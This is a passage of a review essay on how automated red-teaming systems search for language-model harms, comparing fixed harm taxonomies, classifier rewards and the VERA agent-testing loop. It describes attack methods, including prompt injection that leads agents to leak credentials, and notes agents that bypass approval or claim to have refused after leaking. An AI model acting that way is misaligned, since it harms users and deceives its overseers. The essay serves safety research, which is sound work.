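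In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied this method to red teaming language models. Their grid had ten styles and ten harm categories, which they expanded from the list used by the safety classifier Llama Guard. The system chose a cell before writing each prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts were weak. It discarded about 24% of new prompts because their wording was too close to that of the prompts they came from. For the rest, a judge model compared the target model's replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the system kept the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

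After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models. Training one of these models to refuse prompts from earlier runs cut the success rate of similar prompts from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers repeated the search on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The search is useful for repairing a model's behaviour within the ten categories.

But the generator can't add an eleventh category to the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance, and suggest discovering them automatically as future work. They also tried the method on cybersecurity, using ten tactics from MITRE ATT&CK as one axis. ATT&CK has no category for AI agents that run attacks by themselves, so this grid would lack one too.

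An unlisted harm could still get into the grid under the wrong label, because the system labels each prompt with the category it requested, without checking that the prompt fits, and the judge considers only which reply is more unsafe. To measure success, the researchers used GPT-4 to decide whether a reply was unsafe and Llama Guard to decide whether it broke the rule for its assigned category. Replies that only GPT-4 marked as unsafe would be worth reading for new harms. With 100 prompts in a grid, this would take an afternoon, but the paper does not report anyone doing so.

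### Fourteen rows from a classifier

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 14 harm categories and 11 styles (154 cells) to train the models that write the prompts. The categories range from violent crimes to false information about elections, and the researchers copied them and their definitions from the classifier Llama Guard 3.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) traces the 13 categories of a related classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, to a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. So the rows probably come from a top-down taxonomy.

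In each training step, the system picks a cell and a generator writes a prompt for it. Llama Guard 3 estimates how likely the target's reply is to be unsafe, and how likely it is to belong to the requested category. Another model estimates how likely the prompt is to have the requested style. The reward multiplies the three estimates, averaged over possible replies:

reward = P(unsafe) × P(requested category) × P(requested style)

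If the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the generator's reward is 0.36. A harmful reply that fits none of the 14 categories well gets a low reward even if the classifier labels it unsafe.

The researchers report two measures of the finished grid. Coverage is the fraction of cells that are filled. The QD-Score is the sum of P(unsafe) for the best prompt in each filled cell, so its maximum here is 154. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the system reached 96% coverage and a QD-Score of 102.2. The next-best method for training prompt generators reached 74% and 80.2.

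Coverage measures only the share of cells in the given grid that contain a prompt, even one that rarely works. For one target, the original benchmark data filled 12% of the cells, or about 18, but its QD-Score was only 2.2, an average of roughly 0.12 per filled cell. Coverage also doesn't account for harm categories missing from the grid. Adding a fifteenth category with all 11 cells empty would lower the 96% to 90%.

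Wang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the model that judged style. When a different model relabeled the styles, their system still ranked first. However, they kept Llama Guard's harm scores, so they used the same classifier to reward the generators and to evaluate their outputs.

They point out that other taxonomies could replace theirs without changing the core algorithm, and leave the comparison to future work. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, since a developer could add a category for chatbots that talk lonely adults into dropping their friends, and the search might then fill it with useful examples. But the developer would first have to know about this harm, and would also need a classifier that recognises it.

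### Breaking a category into parts

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator more freedom within each category. The system can start from just a label, such as "hate speech". A model breaks the label into components, such as coded language and discriminatory narratives, then identifies settings where each might occur, such as social media, news commentary or work. Another part of the system writes test prompts for these situations.

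The components could well include finer divisions that no taxonomy lists. The system also reads research papers to find new attack methods, so its list of methods can grow, but its list of harms doesn't grow in the same way. In the main test of this ability, the researchers supplied all 314 categories at the lowest level of the AIR taxonomy, which its developers drew from government regulations and company policies.

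A relevance checker also compares revised prompts with the original category and replaces those that stray too far. This is reasonable, since a test of hate speech should be about hate speech. But someone looking for new harms would want to see prompts that have drifted away from every listed category. The system could easily keep the rejected prompts in a separate file.

Against one Llama model, 90% of the tests succeeded, compared with 21% of the human-written prompts in a benchmark covering the same categories. To show that the tests were diverse, Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successful prompts from three broad categories, which spread about as widely as those of the human-written prompts. The plot shows that the text varied, but the harms may not have. A mapping between the model's components and the 314 categories would have been more informative, but they don't report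 one.

### A target that keeps changing

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) train a prompt generator without a grid. The generator can write any prompt, and its reward is the probability, according to Llama Guard 2, that the target's reply is harmful. Periodically, the researchers train the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restart the generator from scratch. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the generator has to find different ones.

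Attacking a changing target worked much better than attacking an unchanging one. Prompts from the new method succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained on prompts from the older method. The older method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on prompts from the new method. The extra training took only about 6% more time.

The researchers also found that a popular measure of diversity, the distance between prompts' embeddings, can be large even when the prompts concern the same harm. For example, the older method had produced many differently worded prompts about privacy. They therefore proposed "categorical distance", which is 0 for two prompts in the same Llama Guard 2 category and 1 for two prompts in different categories.

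Categorical distance corrects one mistake but can treat an entirely new harm as a familiar one. If the classifier puts the new harm under privacy, its distance from an ordinary privacy prompt is 0. The table compares the four systems on these points.

| System | The generator may invent | Fixed in advance | What the diversity score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Wording and scenarios | 10 harm categories and 10 styles | How little the prompts' wording overlaps |
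| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Wording and scenarios | 14 harm categories, 11 styles and the classifier | How much of the grid is filled, and how harmful the replies are |
| AutoRedTeamer | Components, scenarios and methods of attack | 314 harm categories and the relevance check | How widely the prompts' embeddings spread |
| Active Attacks | Any prompt that the classifier rewards | The classifier and its categories | How often two prompts fall into different categories |

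A new harm might raise the scores for wording and embeddings, but so would an old harm described in unusual words. Scores based on categories can't show that a harm is new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "novelty score" that measures how far a prompt is from known examples and public benchmark patterns. Its coverage score counts how many of six fixed threat categories the search has reached.

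### Why an unknown harm earns little

A generator learns to write more of whatever earns a reward. Suppose ten of its early prompts lead the target to isolate a lonely adult, and ten others lead it to insult a minority. A classifier trained on hate speech might score the insults 0.95 and the warmly worded isolating replies only 0.03. Training then makes the prompts that produce insults more common, and the prompts that produce isolating replies will probably disappear, no matter how easily they work on the target.

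Retraining the target, as Yun and colleagues do, lowers the reward for harms the generator has already found but can't raise the reward for a harm the classifier overlooks. The researchers showed that their method also works with a different safety classifier, but switching classifiers doesn't help if both miss the same harm.

Classifiers can generalize to some topics missing from their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained with four risk topics left out. On three of them it did about as well as a version trained on all topics, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%, which is poor for a choice between safe and unsafe. The other three may have had more in common with the topics left in the training data. A new harm that resembles an old one therefore has some chance of earning a reward, while a very unfamiliar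 one has much less.

The limit can also pass from one system to the next. The coverage of a classifier trained on model-written examples is "bounded by taxonomy resolution", according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such classifier. If a developer uses such a classifier to reward a prompt generator, and another developer trains a chatbot on the resulting prompts, a gap in the original taxonomy can carry through to the chatbot.

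### Grids without harm categories

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) uses a grid without a harm axis. Its axes are strategy type, text encoding and prompt length, with six options each. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and found that the models tested had different weaknesses.

But every prompt contained the same vague placeholder request for something harmful, so the search varied only the method of attack and couldn't discover a new harm. Mitra suggests using established harm taxonomies in later work, which would again limit the search to a fixed list of harms.

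The scoring is also different, with a simple program that looks for phrases that usually mean a refusal and gives a higher score the fewer it finds. This avoids relying on a classifier trained on known harms, but a reply to a harmless question would also get the top score. The program can't help with harms that models don't refuse, such as bad advice given in a friendly tone.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026) makes a more promising change. It groups prompts with similar text instead of using a grid, so a group can appear without anyone having named it. As with clusters of conversations, someone would still have to read each group to decide whether it contains a new harm.

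### Sampling first and defining the harm afterwards

Three years earlier, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, had reversed the usual order. They argued that red teaming adds little if a classifier can already recognise the failure, because developers could use the classifier to filter the training data or the model's outputs. This seems too strong, since filters make mistakes and the retraining experiment with Rainbow Teaming shows that prompts for known harms can improve a model a great deal. But red teaming with such a classifier does add little to the search for unknown failures.

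Their main experiment looked for false statements by GPT-3:

1. They asked the model for interesting facts, used k-means to cluster the embeddings of its answers, and sampled evenly from the clusters to get a varied set of 20,000 statements.
2. Paid workers labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels.
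3. They trained a generator to write prompts that led GPT-3 to produce statements the classifiers considered false, with an extra reward for variety.

The generator learned to write about American politics, especially Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. GPT-3 often continued this text with what looked like political misinformation. The classifiers rated 74% of these continuations false, compared with 30% of the original sample. Very few of the false statements in the training data were about politics, so nobody had directed the generator to the subject.

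The 74% figure deserves some caution because it comes from the classifiers that the generator was trained to satisfy. On test data, these classifiers correctly identified only 44% of the false statements. Many of the published continuations are also garbled fragments, which are hard to call true or false.

A comparison provides better evidence for the method. The researchers repeated the last step with classifiers trained on an existing set of true and false claims. These classifiers rated 95% of the new continuations false, but the text was mostly violent or toxic and made no factual claims. The generator had exploited a weakness in the classifiers rather than in GPT-3. The same happened when the researchers used labels from ChatGPT instead of people.

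The researchers had planned to use only the labels true and false, but when they looked at the sample they saw many opinions and vague or obscure statements that fitted neither, so they added "neither" as a third label. This made the classifiers harder to fool. The researchers had also relied on their own judgement earlier, when they chose falsehood as the subject and asked GPT-3 for facts. The labelling depended on human judgement too, and the two workers who labelled each statement chose the same label only 60.5% of the time.

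Political misinformation was not new in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy already covered misinformation, so the finding is at most a finer division of that category. The experiment did show that researchers can revise their definition of a failure after seeing what a model produces, which a search with a fixed grid doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues leave to future work the harder case, in which the searchers start with no idea what a failure looks like.

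### How instructions frame the search

People who do red teaming also work from fixed lists of harm categories. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examines how practitioners build their tests. One reused a dataset with 14 harm categories, and another set 22 categories before starting. A third considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in an existing taxonomy. The study concludes that such practitioners judged diversity within the categories they were given and overlooked risks outside them.

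*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the instructions used in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some were only a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk area and listed its subcategories.

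The researchers then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers and had a model rewrite each one for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five target models. Of these 22,500 attempts, about 20,800 produced usable results.

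| Instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad harm named | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm named | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effects of examples and definitions are uncertain because each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so something else about those texts could explain the gaps. If the effect of definitions is real, it is a problem for anyone who gives testers a full taxonomy.

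The kind of harm named in the instructions affected success nearly as much as the target model did. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. From a starting rate of 17%, these shifts would raise success to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

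That conclusion is sensible but goes slightly beyond the experiment, which measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm they revealed. A more direct test would give some testers a list and others only a general request, then have coders who don't know which group is which count the harms that no taxonomy covers.

The simulation also included no human testers. The review shows that red-teaming instructions vary widely, and older psychological research shows that wording affects people's decisions, but neither shows how much a harm list narrows what human red-teamers find. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to study this with people. Until then, they recommend that developers publish or at least describe their instructions alongside their results. A report that found no psychological harm is weak evidence of its absence if the testers weren't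 asked to look for it.

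## Language models that propose their own risk categories

Most automated red-teaming systems write prompts within harm categories supplied by people. Researchers can instead describe an AI product to a language model and ask what could go wrong, without giving it any categories. The answers can include harms that haven't happened yet and so don't appear in chat logs, complaints or threat reports. The answers can also be repetitive, implausible or already well known.

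### What models left out in 2024

In an early test, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared models' answers with news coverage. The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI from 30 countries, published between 2020 and mid-2023. For each article, a model summarised the technology and any negative impacts mentioned. An algorithm grouped the impacts into ten topics, which the researchers labelled by hand.

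They then gave several models 514 descriptions of technologies and asked for one negative impact of each. GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answered without extra training. The researchers gave two other models, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, extra training (fine-tuning) on about 32,000 examples from the news. The table gives the share of answers in six of the ten categories.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
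|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content that people can't detect | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

None of GPT-4's 514 answers mentioned undetectable AI content or autonomous systems. At the rate found in the news, about ten would have covered the first category and six the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-4 could give only one answer for each technology, so the result shows which harms it didn't put first. For a self-driving car, for example, it might have chosen job losses over crashes. It might have named the missing harms if the researchers had asked for ten impacts each time.

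Both fine-tuned models covered all ten categories, but about 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's weren't negative impacts, a mistake the other two models never made. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage, because their training examples and the ten categories came from the same collection of news articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no category in the news coverage for alienation or loss of agency, which academic taxonomies include, so a model trained on these articles would probably seldom propose either.

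Crashes and deepfakes were familiar harms by 2024, so the experiment shows that training changes which known harms a model proposes, but not that a model can discover a new one. The plausibility ratings were also lenient. The researchers rated none of the negative impacts that the models proposed as implausible. They rated even the use of Neuralink's brain implants for mind control "somewhat plausible".

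*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes another early system, a tool for people designing AI applications. It uses a model to read a designer's prompt and propose uses, the people each use might affect, and possible harms. It shows these suggestions beneath news articles about related incidents, so users can see which harms have happened and which are only a model's guesses. In a study of 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool.

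### Why one model tends to repeat privacy and bias

A language model produces text that is likely given its training data and the prompt. People who write about AI risks often mention privacy and bias, so a model asked a general question about risks is likely to name them. Training a model to give sensible, helpful answers may strengthen this tendency, because naming a generic risk is rarely wrong.

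Giving a model a role can lead it to describe harms that it would otherwise rarely mention, though the role can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model mentions a particular harm in 0.5% of its answers about companion chatbots. The chance that the harm appears at least once in 20 answers is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If telling the model to answer as the parent of a teenage user raises the 0.5% to 10%, that chance becomes 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

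People also tend to concentrate on a few kinds of harm. In the user study in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), privacy and well-being made up 79.1% of the responses from participants who hadn't engaged with speculative stories. Those who had engaged with the stories spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. Because the 17 types were a fixed list, the result shows that stories broadened people's thinking but doesn't show that anyone thought of a new type of harm.

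### A network of simulated stakeholders

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, combine many roles and control which agents read each other's ideas. Their test case is a companion chatbot, and the method has three stages:

1. **Finding roles.** The system starts with a developer, a designer, a decision-maker, an end user and a regulator. A model playing each role names other people who affect the chatbot or are affected by it. The system merges roles with similar embeddings and repeats the process until no new roles appear or it reaches a limit. The roles it added include a parent and a clinical pharmacist.
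2. **Connecting them and passing ideas on.** If one role named another, a link runs from the first to the second. The system removes weak links and breaks any loops, so ideas travel in one direction. In a small-world network, most links join closely related roles, and a few connect distant groups. In each round, an agent reads the risks that its immediate predecessors wrote in the previous round, then writes its own. If a developer agent warns that heavy traffic could crash the chatbot, a parent agent might add that a distressed teenager could lose contact with it at night. Moderator agents remove duplicates between rounds, with instructions to keep minority views.
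3. **Ranking the risks.** Each risk gets a score based on the positions in the network of the roles that raised it.

The most distinctive ranking uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose a developer and a designer each link to a parent, who links to a teacher and a child. The four shortest paths from the developer and designer to the teacher and child all run through the parent, so the parent's unscaled score is 4 and everyone else's is 0. The system therefore ranks a risk raised by the parent above one raised only by the developer.

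Zhou and colleagues compared several versions with a single model given one prompt, and with Plurals, a system whose agents take different roles but have no such network. Five AI ethicists, recruited through the research platform Prolific, rated the risks. The quality score combines a risk's plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and specificity to the product. Both scores run from 1 to 5.

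| Method | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Plurals | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Hierarchy | 3.73 | 2.95 |
| Random network, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, ranked by number of links | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| The same, with only the five starting roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |

The last row suggests that the network matters less than the paper's title implies. With five roles, the small-world network's output was hardly more novel than a single model's, and its quality was lower. Letting the list of roles grow raised novelty by 1.12 points, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by 0.26. A developer might get much of the benefit just by asking a model to answer as 30 different people.

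The experts also rated novelty on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to five points. If the conversion was linear, the half-point lead over Plurals was only a quarter of a point on the original scale.

A more serious problem is that the experts never rated risks that an agent proposed but no practitioner had thought of. Zhou and colleagues compared the systems' proposals with 244 risks from workshops with 45 AI practitioners, and used only the 108 workshop risks that matched at least one proposal. The other 136 (56%) matched none. The novelty score therefore measures how unusual a risk seemed among those that people had already suggested.

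A high novelty score is weak evidence that a risk category is new. For example, the simulated parent received the top score, 5, for warning that people might rely too much on the chatbot and fail to develop real relationships. Weidinger and colleagues had already listed overreliance on humanlike systems in 2021, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research documents the harm.

A second experiment tested whether the agents' ideas helped people think more broadly. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started with a list of risks from practitioners, and six started with a list of the same length from the agents. All the teams used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which people write down the consequences of a product, then the consequences of those, and so on.

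Teams with the agents' list found 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups named 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later consequences. Teams with the list also named more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) but fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). These results are encouraging, though 11 teams is a small sample. The researchers sorted the risks into the domains of Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy, so the comparison measures the diversity of risks within known categories.

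The practitioners' starting list included the danger that users "may feel harmed if the chatbot changes", which is close to the grief over lost companions that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit. The agents' starting list omitted this danger, but both lists were samples from longer ones, so the agents may have proposed it elsewhere. The agents' list also included isolation and responses that subtly guide users' choices, but not a chatbot persuading a lonely adult to drop their friends.

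### Duplicates, rejections and omissions

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many proposals are useful. It also used the Futures Wheel, but with agents as the participants. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, each received a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". The agents worked separately on four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for people considering assisted dying.

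After 30 runs for each product, the averages for the toy and the griefbot were:

| | Consequences | Classified as risks | Left after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 86 | 32 | 27 |
| Griefbot | 110 | 58 | 47 |

About 16% of the toy's risks and 19% of the griefbot's were therefore duplicates. Across repeated runs, the number of different risks stopped growing after about 20. This suggests that the model could produce no more new risks with those prompts, but it is weak evidence that the list was complete. In a comparison of three models, for example, environmental impacts were almost absent from the results.

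Seven specialists then reviewed the risks the agents had proposed for the three less mature products and added 19 more. For the toy, they added electronic waste and the risk that a child tells the toy about abuse without the school or police finding out. They also suggested that children could grieve when a company discontinues a toy. Knox and colleagues had already listed a very similar harm for AI companions, so a search of existing taxonomies might have found this risk.

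The researchers had asked for systemic risks, meaning those with wide effects on society, but individual specialists judged between 8% and 47% of a product's risks not to be systemic. They rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because these applied to any AI product, and others because the cause was implausible. One specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists also rejected risks that were vague, affected only individuals or seemed beneficial, so the rates don't measure implausibility alone.

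A larger group of 170 professionals rated the risks the agents proposed as fairly plausible. The risks' average novelty scores ranged from 2.64 to 2.99 out of 5, depending on the product, which is modest for a method meant to look far ahead. The specialists still found the lists useful because they didn't have to start from a blank page, and one said the lists included risks they had never thought about in that way.

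AI assistance may help less with specialised products. Govers (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. AI improved the assessment of a companion chatbot but not of an application for allocating kidneys. Govers recommends that AI give only hints in the early stages, and only when a team is stuck.

### VERA: from research papers to working tests

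VERA collects harms from published research and tests whether AI agents can be made to cause them. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop that maintains three trees, one each for risks, attack methods and the environments in which agents work.

One branch, about leaked passwords, shows how the loop works. Its final test goal comes from the paper, but the numbers of papers in the first two steps are invented.

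1. A search agent starts with broad terms and retrieves papers. Four of them describe AI agents that reveal passwords. VERA adds a category only if at least five distinct papers or attack scenarios support it, so nothing happens yet.
2. A fifth paper appears, and the search agent adds "credential disclosure" to the risk tree. If it has also created a category called "secret leakage" for the same thing, it merges the two. It then looks for thin branches and unfamiliar terms to guide its next search.
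3. VERA combines the new category with a method, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the agent reads), and an environment, such as a site for storing code. A model turns the combination into a specific goal: exposing a repository's protected credentials during ordinary coding work.
4. A model writes one script that creates a repository containing a password and another that checks whether the password has leaked.
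5. The agent under test works in a sandbox while a second agent spends up to ten turns trying to make it leak the password. The checking script gives priority to the state of the environment, then to the record of the agent's actions. It relies on the agent's own account only if the reply itself is the harm, since an agent might claim to have refused after leaking the password.
6. VERA saves the confirmed result and uses it to guide later searches and tests.

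The search covered about 800 papers and produced 124 risks, 77 methods and 30 environments, which could form 286,440 combinations. VERA sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and method, removed incompatible or repetitive combinations, and kept 39,078 goals. Of these, 1,600 (4%) became finished tests.

On average across four agent products, attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacking agent could only send messages, and in 93.9% when it could also alter what the tools returned. A successful run is much stronger evidence than an expert's plausibility rating, because an agent carried out the harmful action. But the rates apply only to the finished tests, not to all 39,078 goals, and the attacking agent adapted its approach whenever the target resisted.

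The scripts that judge the results can also be wrong, because models write them. In harmless versions of the tests, agents passed only 70.5% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that such a failure may mean the test itself is faulty.

### Can VERA get ahead of researchers?

The five-source rule keeps out odd ideas from a single paper, but it also makes VERA slow to identify new harms. If only one research team has described a harm, VERA usually won't include it until others have described it too. Feng and colleagues suggest adding databases of software vulnerabilities and security companies' warnings, which would shorten the delay, although someone would still have to notice the harm and publish it first.

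VERA can go beyond the literature by combining known risks with new settings. For example, researchers may have studied leaked passwords in email but not in a payment system. Testing the payment system could reveal a weakness that no paper describes, although it would be a subcategory of an existing category in a harm taxonomy.

Feedback from tests offers a better chance of finding an entirely new category, because an agent may do something nobody expected. But each script checks only for its own goal. If an agent keeps the password secret but deletes the repository, the test records no violation. VERA saves the full record of each run, so an analyst could search for such side effects. Feng and colleagues don't report any category that began this way.

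The method also works better for some harms than others. A leaked password leaves evidence in a sandbox. A chatbot that isolates a lonely adult is harder to detect, because the conversation may only look friendly and the sandbox contains no real person whose friendships could suffer.

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop for training safety classifiers. It also collects threats from research, but its feedback comes from the classifier's mistakes on recordings of agents at work. For example, if the classifier misses attacks that take effect only after a delay, the system adds more of them to its taxonomy and training data. On one benchmark, classifiers trained this way averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for existing ones. This is good evidence that the training data was useful, but not that the taxonomy contained a new harm, because the same system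 generated the examples that the classifier got wrong.

### When to add a category

Systems that expand their own taxonomies need a rule for deciding whether something deserves a new category. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of safety classifiers for AI agents, gives a clear one. The taxonomy has three fixed dimensions: where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Developers can change only the specific categories within each dimension, in two ways:

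- They add a category if a new kind of agent creates a risk, failure or harm that the existing categories can't express precisely.
- They sharpen an existing category if its basic idea still applies but needs a more specific meaning in the new setting.

OpenClaw agents, for instance, can keep information between sessions and may need a person's approval for some actions, so the developers added categories for contaminated sessions and for agents that bypass approval. They also added a category for legal, compliance and audit problems to the ten kinds of harm in the original ATBench benchmark, which comes from the same project.

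For the coding agent Codex, the old category of unauthorised disclosure was kept but specified to include passwords in code repositories, private settings and logs. In VERA, the same harm might become a new branch of the risk tree. Counting new categories is therefore a poor way to measure discovery, because one team can add a category for a harm that another team covers by clarifying an existing one.

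The rule is sensible, although people could disagree about what "precisely" means. Applying it to grief over a discontinued AI companion would probably lead to a new category rather than a sharper definition of "overreliance". Fixing the three dimensions makes results comparable across different agents, but leaves no separate place for information such as who was harmed.

### From a proposed harm to a confirmed one

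A harm that a model proposes is a hypothesis. It may be reasonable and worth testing, but listing it doesn't show that an AI system can cause it, let alone that anyone has suffered it. The table shows how different kinds of evidence would support the claim that a chatbot can persuade a lonely adult to drop their friends.

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A model includes it in a list of risks | The harm is conceivable |
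| Experts rate it as likely | Informed people find it believable |
| A chatbot disparages a simulated user's friends in a test | A chatbot can behave this way |
| Chat logs contain such remarks, and the user stops seeing friends | The harm has probably happened |

Most of the evidence about model-generated risks is in the first two rows. VERA provides evidence for the third row, for agents that use software tools. None of these studies tracked how many of its proposed harms later occurred.

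Researchers could use old proposals to estimate how often the harms that models propose later occur. Allaham and Diakopoulos used news published up to June 2023, so their models' answers could now be compared with more than three years of later incidents. Researchers would need to separate harms that had already happened by 2023 from predictions, and to count the failures as carefully as the successes. Anyone repeating the exercise with a newer model would also need to make sure that its training data didn't include the later incidents.

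Developers can check model-generated risks against other kinds of evidence. For example, if an agent proposes that a toy might fail to pass on a child's report of abuse, the developer can write a test for that failure and search the toy's conversation logs for it. If the search reliably detects such cases but finds none in a million randomly sampled conversations, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, that they occur in fewer than about 3 per million.

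A search of past conversations can't settle whether a proposed risk is real if the risk is a catastrophe or involves a product that nobody has built. Developers may still have good reason to prepare for such a harm before an incident occurs. They should mark it as anticipated, as Weidinger and colleagues did in 2021, and record which tests, if any, support it.
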